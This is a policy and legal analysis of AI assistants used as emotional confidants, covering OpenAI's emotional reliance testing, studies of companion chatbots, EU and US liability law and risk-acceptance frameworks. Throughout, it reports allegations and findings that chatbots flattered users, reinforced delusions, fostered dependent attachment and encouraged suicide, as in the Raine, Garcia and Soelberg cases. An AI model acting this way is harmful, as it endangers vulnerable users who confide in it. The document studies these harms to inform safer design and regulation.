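Signs in a text can't establish a diagnosis, since a novelist may write convincing despair and someone in a manic episode may ask only about company registration. Some mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5–15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range is compatible with the 0.07% figure, which is the share of people who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, because most people who are prone to delusions aren't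 having an episode at any given time. The 5–15% range is useful for estimating how many users a flattering model could put at risk.

Outside testers agreed that GPT-5 was safer, with reservations. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The MIT lab that worked on the March studies found that it did much better in simulated crises, but Khaleej Times reports that it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, a problem close to what OpenAI's emotional reliance test is meant to cover.

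### After it became a standard test

OpenAI first used the test routinely for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) lists an emotional reliance score of 0.688 for the August version of GPT-5. The same version had scored 0.507 two weeks earlier. The October version's score rose from 0.976 to 0.986. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. Anyone comparing scores from different documents could mistake a change in the test for progress in the model.

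GPT-5.1 Instant then scored 0.945, meaning that 5.5% of its replies on the test were bad, about four times the 1.4% of the model it replaced. An early trial with live users also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and continued to investigate. The slower GPT-5.1 Thinking also did slightly worse on the test, but clearly better with live users. With a standard test in place, somebody was bound to notice the decline and had to explain it, but a lower score alone did not stop the launch.

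OpenAI has since added tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which it announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It also replays old conversations with new models, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Part of that drop could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for checking several categories at once. By September 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra specifically for users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance.

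### Benefit and harm in other research

People have understandable reasons to confide in an assistant, and a provider that considered only the risks would miss why this use keeps growing. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions in which users valued being able to talk at any hour, anonymously, without being judged and without burdening a friend. Some rehearsed difficult conversations before having them with the person concerned. People who post on Reddit aren't typical of all users.

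The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots built for the purpose. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites early randomised trials in which chatbots with scripted exercises reduced depression and anxiety. It also cites an analysis of more than 35 studies that found moderate to large effects on distress and depression, with generative chatbots doing especially well. These results make it plausible that a general assistant can help too, but trials of scripted exercises don't show what happens when someone talks to ChatGPT late into the night.

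On Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, the purpose of a conversation seems to matter more to users' well-being than its length. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 adult users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Overall, people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, but those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

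People with fewer friends were also more likely to use a chatbot for companionship, so low well-being may be a cause of this use as well as a result. The researchers accounted for the size of people's social networks, but a single survey can't establish which came first.

These results fit Anthropic's finding that Claude users' well-being was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. They fit less well with the OpenAI and MIT trial, in which heavier use was associated with worse outcomes. The three studies involved different products and people, and none of them randomly assigned the amount of use. Providers should therefore be careful about using hours of conversation as their main warning sign.

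Zhang and colleagues also found that people describe their own use poorly. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "partner". A provider that only asked users to select their main reason would have missed most of the people who described the relationship this way.

Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, about three years before OpenAI made such a test part of its release process. The advantage of starting from a model's behaviour is that Anthropic could test for flattery without knowing that millions of people would confide in assistants. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, while OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of unhealthy attachment. Anthropic's figure is far higher because it also includes ordinary requests for advice.

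The case of Sophie Rottenberg shows how hard it can be to separate help from harm. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had told a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry, in conversations that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT suggested a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. It is also possible that, without the chatbot, she would have told no one. No study can determine which is true for one person, but both possibilities affect what a provider should do.

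### Forbid, discourage, support or separate

A provider that discovers a use like this can forbid it, discourage it, support it safely or build a separate product for it.

Forbidding the use is the clearest choice, and it makes sense if the model gives dangerous advice and the provider can't fix it soon. OpenAI's model had no training in therapy when Krueger tested it in 2020, so keeping it out of a companion app was reasonable. A ban is much harder to apply to a general assistant. The provider would have to recognise every conversation that turns personal, and it would refuse people just when they asked for help. Kwesi and colleagues note that ChatGPT has several times as many conversations about suicide each week as the US crisis line has contacts, so the line could not easily take everyone a ban turned away.

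Forbidding particular behaviour by the assistant is more practical. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone it believes is under 18. A teenager can still talk to the assistant about a break-up, but it should not offer to replace the former partner.

The provider can discourage the use without blocking it by adding break reminders, making the assistant less warm or having it mention friends and family more often. These measures are cheap and easy to reverse, but a colder assistant isn't necessarily safer. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent a long time with the neutral, professional voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable text users. Some ChatGPT users also felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 replaced the warmer GPT-4o.

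Discouragement can also conflict with the provider's business. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by year's end. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. A provider that measures success by how often people return should have someone outside the product team decide whether the discouragement is working.

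Supporting the use safely is the option closest to what OpenAI has done. The case for it is that people will confide in a general assistant anyway, and some may tell it things they tell nobody else. The provider can then train the model to respond well and help people reach someone who can do more. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person, which chatbots don't provide. OpenAI's trusted contact feature, which began rolling out in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026), may at least alert someone the user knows, but someone who hides their illness from everyone may well not nominate a contact.

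Privacy makes this choice harder. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 people who use chatbots for emotional support which privacy controls would make them more willing to do so, and the ability to delete conversations had the largest effect. But deletion also removes the history that might help a provider notice that someone is getting worse. An extra login step made people feel better protected but less willing to use the chatbot, because it got in their way when they were upset. The main objection to supporting this use is that a better confidant may attract people who would otherwise have called a friend, and none of OpenAI's published measurements would detect that.

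A separate product for emotional support would have a stated purpose. Its provider could define the intended users, check their age, involve clinicians and run a proper trial, much as the medical practice could assess a chatbot that only books appointments. OpenAI took a step in this direction for health questions when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. But many people who confide in an assistant didn't set out to. Among the Character.AI users who came mainly for entertainment and shared their chats, 80% had at least some conversations involving emotional support. The general assistant would still need its safeguards, because a student whose homework chat turns to despair won't switch to another app.

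The strongest option at present for the provider of an open assistant is to let it support people who confide in it but forbid it to encourage exclusive attachment, with stricter limits for teenagers. The provider could add a separate product for people who want structured treatment. There is still no long trial that compares people who confide in an assistant with similar people who don't use one, and follows their friendships as well as their mood. If those who confided in an assistant withdrew from other people, the provider would have good reason to discourage this use, even if users said they felt better.

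## When the provider answers for a use it did not intend

A provider may choose to support people who confide in its assistant, but regulators and courts decide whether it is legally responsible for what happens to them. Under the EU's AI Act, much depends on what the provider says the product is for. American product-liability law gives more weight to how a reasonable manufacturer would have expected people to use it.

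### Intended purpose in the AI Act

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse much as the product safety standards do. The evidence for the intended purpose is what the provider has written or said about the product, including its advertising. Foreseeable misuse can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

These definitions fit a general assistant badly. A teenager who tells ChatGPT that he wants to die is using it as intended if it is meant for talking about anything, but he is predictably misusing it if the terms of use forbid such conversations. A careful assessor would plan for such conversations in either case.

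The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Most are classed that way because they are intended for a listed use, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who can borrow money. The provider of a high-risk system must assess foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. But misuse, however common, doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, so providers have a strong reason to keep the listed uses out of a system's intended purpose.

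### Whether terms of use settle the matter

The simplest way for a provider to try to avoid responsibility for high-risk uses is to forbid them in its terms. In January 2025 lawyers still disagreed about whether this would work, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance thought providers could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. Regulators might reply that a provider whose policy allows a high-risk use has accepted it as part of the product.

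The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Banning a use in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For example, a provider whose terms forbid screening job applicants could not rely on that ban if its website showed a recruiter using the system to rank CVs.

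That reading is sensible, since otherwise one sentence in the small print could override what the provider advertises. But it leaves a gap, because a provider that excludes recruitment in all its materials could probably keep its assistant off the high-risk list even if thousands of recruiters ignore the ban.

Responsibility can also move to the deployer. If the bank began using its help-desk assistant to decide who gets a loan, it would change the system's intended purpose and could take on a provider's duties. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called these provisions a "massive time bomb", because one employee who sorts CVs with a forbidden tool might make the employer a provider without any manager knowing.

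The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

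Even then, the confidant role will mostly fall outside them, because emotional support is not a listed use. "Emotion recognition" is on the list, but the Act limits the term to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. An assistant that infers from a typed message that someone is miserable is therefore not covered, though one that infers it from the user's voice might be.

The Act's bans depend less on purpose. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. A provider can break these bans through a system's effect, even if that effect was not the system's objective. A regulator could try to use them against an assistant that encouraged a child to depend on it. The ban on exploitation would be harder to apply to an assistant that exploited a person's loneliness, because the ban covers vulnerability due to age, disability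 or social or economic situation.

### Reporting a death or serious harm

Lawmakers added separate duties that apply to general-purpose models whatever their intended use. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, and the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for providers that have signed it.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
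|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The model's involvement can be indirect, and a reasonable suspicion that it caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers what happened, who was hurt, which model was involved and what the company intends to do. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

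The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If a father sends OpenAI his dead son's transcripts on 1 March and an employee reads them that day, the report is due by 11 March. If the message instead sits with customer support for two months, as Allan Brooks's warnings nearly did, the Code doesn't specify whether the company became aware when a support agent opened it or only when the safety team did. The law firm Latham & Watkins also finds the criteria for reporting unclear.

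Signatories have agreed to search for incidents in sources such as police reports and the press, so they can't just wait for complaints. They must also update their risk report to the AI Office if a material change in how people use the model undermines the report's conclusions.

High-risk systems have a separate reporting duty, which will start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank. The Commission is already questioning providers of the largest models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed.

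An injured user can seek compensation separately under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, so a provider can't end the case by showing that its terms described a narrower use.

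### Foreseeable use in American product liability

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for an injury caused by a defective product even if it took care. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the manufacturer was careless. Adam Raine's parents make both kinds of claim in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They claim that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people of the danger.

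Courts long ago stopped defining "intended use" narrowly. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), the company argued that collisions were not an intended use of its cars. The federal appeals court held that crashes are foreseeable, so the manufacturer must take reasonable care to make them less deadly.

Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has had two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It fails the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible. Misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

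On that standard, OpenAI would struggle to show that nobody could have expected a teenager to tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, because it had trained the model to suggest a helpline when someone did. Even then, the family must also prove that the design was defective and that it helped to cause the death.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

A court must first decide whether a chatbot is a product, since strict liability doesn't normally apply to services or ideas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check ages, but not for claims about ideas in the messages. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

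That was a decision to let the case continue, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's account was true. No jury tested her account. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement was not an admission of fault and did not set a precedent.

American websites usually have another defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that protects them from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. It never suited them well, because the company's own software writes the replies.

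OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits by June 2026, according to Stan. A San Francisco court is handling many of them together under a February 2026 order, the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which covers the suits brought by the Raines and by Brooks. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12 cases in the original group.

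The table separates what plaintiffs say from what judges have decided in four of the disputes.

| Dispute | Allegation | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI | The app's design led to her son's suicide | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled |
| The San Francisco group against OpenAI | ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide | One court will coordinate the cases |
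| The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself | The federal case can continue alongside the state one |
| A stalking victim against OpenAI | The company ignored her warnings about her ex-boyfriend | His account had to stay blocked for the time being |

None of these rulings found that a chatbot caused an injury. The Soelberg decision, reported in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), was about whether two courts could hear related cases at once. A headline that OpenAI "can't escape" a lawsuit may refer only to a procedural ruling like this one.

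On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and the state wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

Other plaintiffs describe uses that an assessor might not have listed together. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law filed three cases. One is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. His family says that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT led him towards suicide through philosophical conversations. Another is about Mariah Hill, who wanted to communicate with someone who had died. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT then drew her into psychosis.

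Medical advice has also led to lawsuits. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says that it mixed inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance and delayed his treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). OpenAI will find it hard to call health questions unexpected, since practical guidance, including health advice, is among the most common uses of ChatGPT. It can still argue that the advice did not cause the injury.

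### How OpenAI has replied

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that it urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Both counts could be right, so a jury would need to read the messages between the ones that urged him to seek help.

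Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company also argues that he misused the product and that its terms limit its liability. The misuse argument is weak if the use was predictable. The terms are an even weaker defense against people who never accepted them, such as Soelberg's mother.

OpenAI has a better argument when the plaintiff says it should have stopped a particular person, because a provider can know that a few users in a billion will plan violence without knowing which ones. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn.

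The stalking case is different because the victim says she did tell the company. According to the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she named the user and described the fake clinical reports about her that he was making with ChatGPT and sending to her family and colleagues. In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed. Her lawyer says the company had refused to do so for months, and the dates on her messages should show who is right.

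### Companion-chatbot laws and medical devices

Some American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and whether a general assistant counts as one depends on each law's definition. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. A provider could argue that it did not design its assistant to simulate such a relationship.

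The argument is harder to make in California. SB 243, which took effect there in January 2026, covers a chatbot that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so an open assistant with memory plausibly qualifies whatever its provider intended. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so the bank's help desk would probably be exempt.

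Both states require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. They also require reminders that the user is talking to software, though California requires them only in some circumstances. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

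Intended use matters most in American medical-device law. Software can be a device only if it is intended for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. OpenAI has accordingly described ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't have to accept such a statement, because its rules let it infer intent from a product's design, advertising and distribution, and from the company's knowledge that people use the product for an unlabelled purpose.

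In 2021 the agency limited that last kind of evidence. It won't conclude that a company intends a new use solely because the company knows that doctors use an authorised device that way. The limit doesn't clearly protect the provider of an assistant that the agency has never authorised and that patients use without a doctor, but it shows that regulators can distinguish knowing about a use from intending it.

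### Whether looking makes a use foreseeable

Plaintiffs can argue that a use is foreseeable once the provider's own monitoring reveals it, which seems right for anything that happens afterwards. OpenAI published estimates of emotional attachment and suicidal planning among its users in October 2025, and after that it could not plausibly claim to be surprised by such conversations.

The argument proves less about earlier injuries, because a measurement made in 2025 doesn't show what a company should have expected in 2023, though Gretchen Krueger's warnings about Replika users might. The argument also doesn't establish a defect. A provider can foresee that people will ask about medicines and build reasonable safeguards, and a user can still be hurt.

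A provider's duties also depend on what it has learned. Figures for the whole population are a reason to change the model, test it and warn people, but so many flags are wrong that these figures are not enough to make the provider responsible for finding each person in danger. A detailed message about a named user is a much stronger reason to look at that user's account.

The worry is that this rewards companies for not looking. Suppose a provider faces 100 injury claims of $1 million each, and that plaintiffs can prove the harm was foreseeable in 40% of them if the company never studied it, but in 90% if its own data revealed it. Assume that they win whenever they prove this. Not looking would cost $40 million and looking $90 million. If the company then prevented half the injuries, it would still pay $45 million. Looking saves money only if the company prevents more than a certain share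 of the injuries:

**share prevented > 1 − (chance of losing without data / chance of losing with data)**

Here that is 1 − 0.4 / 0.9, or 56%, before counting the cost of monitoring. If courts instead held companies responsible for what they should have known, plaintiffs might win 80% of claims even without the company's data. The share would then fall to 11%, and most useful safeguards would pay for themselves.

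In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were known or *knowable* from the best scientific knowledge of the time. The EU's new directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, but the test is the general state of knowledge, not what the company itself knew. Several studies of emotional reliance have been published, so a provider that avoided the subject would gain little from either rule.

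Providers still have some incentive not to measure dangers, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, and a memo showing that managers ignored a measured danger is far more damaging than no memo. Fixing the problem can also create evidence against the provider. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective. California's courts allow it in strict-liability cases, so OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 could help the families argue that a safer design was already possible.

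Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by requiring every large provider to monitor, so that no company could avoid the evidence by choosing not to collect it. The EU's code requires this of its signatories, and California's annual reports are a step towards it. Lawmakers could also protect some safety reports from use in court, but a broad protection would hide the same evidence from people like the Raines. Requiring all large providers to monitor seems the better choice, with any protection limited to reports that a company sends promptly to a regulator and acts on.

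## Deciding how much remaining risk to accept

A provider has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place, whereas a court judges that decision only after someone is harmed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there are no widely agreed criteria for when an AI risk becomes intolerable. Other industries have several ways of judging whether a risk is acceptable, and these can lead to different conclusions about the same assistant.

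The following illustration shows how. Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them are in acute distress in a given week, which is OpenAI's 2025 estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Each of them gets one relevant answer, and 1% of those answers are bad:

**1,200,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.01 = 18,000 bad answers a week**

The 1% is an assumption, not a measurement of any real assistant. A tenfold reduction, to 0.1%, would leave 1,800 bad answers a week. Most bad answers don't lead to a death, so some calculations below also assume that one in 1,000 leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened. At that rate, which is also invented, there would be 936 deaths a year before the reduction and about 94 after it.

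### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold is a limit that no product may exceed, whatever its benefits. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, uses limits on a person's yearly risk of death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom a risk is imposed. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if people benefit from the activity and the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In June 2025, HSE said it did not intend to change the principles of this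 framework.

Whether the example passes depends on whose risk the assessor calculates.

| Whose yearly risk of death | With 18,000 bad answers a week | With 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| The average user | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 13 million |
| A user in acute distress for four weeks of the year | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| A user in acute distress all year | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |

Under HSE's limits, the risk to the average user is already broadly acceptable, but the risk to someone in distress all year is unacceptable without the tenfold reduction. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance on hazardous installations, says the assessor should consider hypothetical people at greatest risk, which here means the person in distress. By that standard, 18,000 is too high. The reduced figure of 1,800 is tolerable, but the provider must still look for further reductions.

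A fixed limit protects each person, however many others benefit, and a provider can't move it after seeing the result. But HSE set its limits with industrial hazards in mind and calls them guidelines, so a provider that uses them for a chatbot has to explain why they fit.

A very strict limit can also be impossible to check. If an assistant were allowed one catastrophic answer in a billion conversations, then by the rule of three the provider would need 3 billion test conversations without one to show that the assistant met the limit.

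AI companies mostly set another kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. For example, they strengthen safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of skill at cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk and often leaves out the circumstances that lead to harm. Capability would be a poor proxy here, because a model needs no unusual skill to answer a suicidal person badly.

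### As low as reasonably practicable

HSE judges tolerable risks mainly by whether the operator could reasonably do more to reduce them. This test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The operator must adopt a safety measure unless this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

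Suppose the tenfold reduction would cost the provider $200 million a year, and the provider values preventing a death at $10 million. The reduction would avoid about 842,000 bad answers a year. At one death per 1,000 bad answers, that would prevent about 842 deaths, a benefit of $8.4 billion. The provider clearly has to pay for the measure, so 18,000 bad answers a week is not acceptable while the measure is available.

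HSE's test can give a different result from ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the benefit is smaller. If only one bad answer in 100,000 led to a death, the measure would prevent about eight deaths a year, a benefit worth $84 million. The cost would be 2.4 times the benefit, so the measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under HSE's test, the provider might still have to adopt it, because a provider can reject a measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE gives no formula for "grossly", but the larger the initial risk, the further the cost must exceed the benefit before the provider can reject the measure.

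After the reduction, the provider asks the same question about the remaining 1,800. If the next measure would cost $5 billion and prevent two deaths a year, the provider could stop there. HSE acknowledges that some people will still be harmed when a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

For most workplace risks, inspectors don't need these sums because they can compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. Conversational assistants have little established practice to compare with. HSE tells operators of new technology to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what more they could do. If one provider adopts an unusually strict safeguard, competitors can't easily argue that it is impossible, but it doesn't automatically become the standard for everyone.

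The provider must also count any risk a measure shifts onto other people. If the safer assistant refused to discuss overdoses with nurses, the harm to their patients would reduce the measure's benefit. The provider usually supplies the cost estimates and has an interest in making them high, which weakens the test.

### Weighing benefits against harms

A provider can also argue that an assistant does more good than harm. Suppose 5% of the people in distress seek help because of the assistant. That is 90,000 people a week, or five for every bad answer. After the tenfold reduction, there would be 50 for every bad answer. Both versions would pass a comparison with having no assistant, so that comparison gives the provider no reason to make the safer one.

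The provider should therefore compare the versions with each other. If the safer one was more cautious and led only 4.5% to seek help, 9,000 fewer people would do so each week, but the assistant would give 16,200 fewer bad answers. The choice depends on how much helping one person matters relative to avoiding one bad answer, which no measurement can determine. The safer version is better if the two count equally, but worse if helping a person counts twice as much.

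Leaving out benefits would be a mistake, because a provider that considered only harm could always reduce it by refusing to talk to distressed people. ISO's medical device standard also takes benefits into account. The strongest objection to weighing benefits against harms, which HSE also raises, is that it sets no upper limit on harm. A large enough benefit to healthy users could justify almost any harm to a few ill ones. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify.

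### Comparing with what users would otherwise turn to

The medical practice could compare its booking chatbot with its telephone line. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system must be at least as good overall as existing ones. AI companies increasingly use the same idea, which they call marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert opinion, and then estimates how much risk the models add.

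For a distressed user, the baseline might be a friend, a search engine, a web forum or nobody. If 3% of users would have got a harmful response elsewhere, the assistant's 1% rate means 36,000 fewer harmful responses a week. If only 0.5% would have, the assistant adds 9,000. If the assistant's rate were 0.1%, it would improve on both baselines. This comparison is the closest to what users care about, but the evidence for it is weak because nobody knows what most of these people would have done.

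Other baselines are easier to measure but also easier to abuse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, generally supports using marginal risk. GovAI's full analysis lists human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year and the company's own previous model as possible baselines. OpenAI used its previous model as a baseline when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, but improving on a model that flattered users did not by itself make GPT-5 safe enough.

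The baseline can also drift. If a provider accepts any model that is at most 10% worse than the last, the 18,000 bad answers could grow to about 47,000 after ten releases, although no single release looked alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. A provider can prevent the drift by choosing one baseline date and keeping it.

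Comparison with competitors is the least convincing version for everyday harms. If a rival's model already helps people write malware, a criminal can use that one, so a second model with weak safeguards may add little risk. But a lonely person doesn't choose an assistant for its weak safeguards. GovAI cites bad health advice and help with suicide as examples of harms that probably grow with the number of users. If two providers each gave 18,000 bad answers a week, there would be 36,000 in total, and neither provider could justify its share by citing the other's.

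### Consent and fairness

Adults may take risks with their own lives that nobody may impose on them, such as climbing without a rope. Most of the 18,000 probably haven't accepted the risk of a bad answer in this way, even if a provider says they have. They don't know the failure rate, many came for help with something else, and a person in a suicidal crisis is in no state to weigh the risk. People outside the conversation who could be harmed haven't agreed to the risk either.

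The risk is also unevenly spread. All 18,000 bad answers go to the 0.15% of users in distress, while everyone who uses the assistant gets the recipes and translations. HSE recognises that society may reject a hazard with a low average risk because it falls unfairly on the young, the old or the particularly susceptible. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000, slightly lower than the average user's risk in the example. HSE still took firm action, because some of the deaths happened when landlords put their tenants at risk by skipping simple safety checks.

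Averages can also hide unfairness among distressed users. Suppose a tenth of them write in languages that the provider has hardly tested. This group gets bad answers 5.5% of the time and the other distressed users get them 0.5% of the time, for an average of 1%. The provider could reach its tenfold reduction by eliminating bad answers for the larger group and cutting the smaller group's rate to 1%. All 1,800 remaining bad answers would then go to the smaller group.

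Giving every potentially affected person a veto would block the release of almost every product, and HSE warns that rules built around the worst-off person can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Fry, however, objects that risk calculations include assumptions about whose interests matter most, and so tend to exclude marginalised groups. A provider can answer part of that objection by publishing separate failure rates for teenagers, speakers of smaller languages and people in crisis.

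HSE combines these approaches, which seems right for assistants too. A fixed limit on the risk to the most exposed group comes first, and no benefit to other users can override it. Below the limit, the provider keeps reducing the risk until the burden of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Comparisons with alternatives are useful evidence at that stage, but they shouldn't replace the limit.

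### Commitment 4 of the EU's Code

Commitment 4 of the EU's code of practice requires a company to write down how it will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable (Samwald et al.).

For each risk, the company defines tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might be the ability to break into a small company's network without help. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far.

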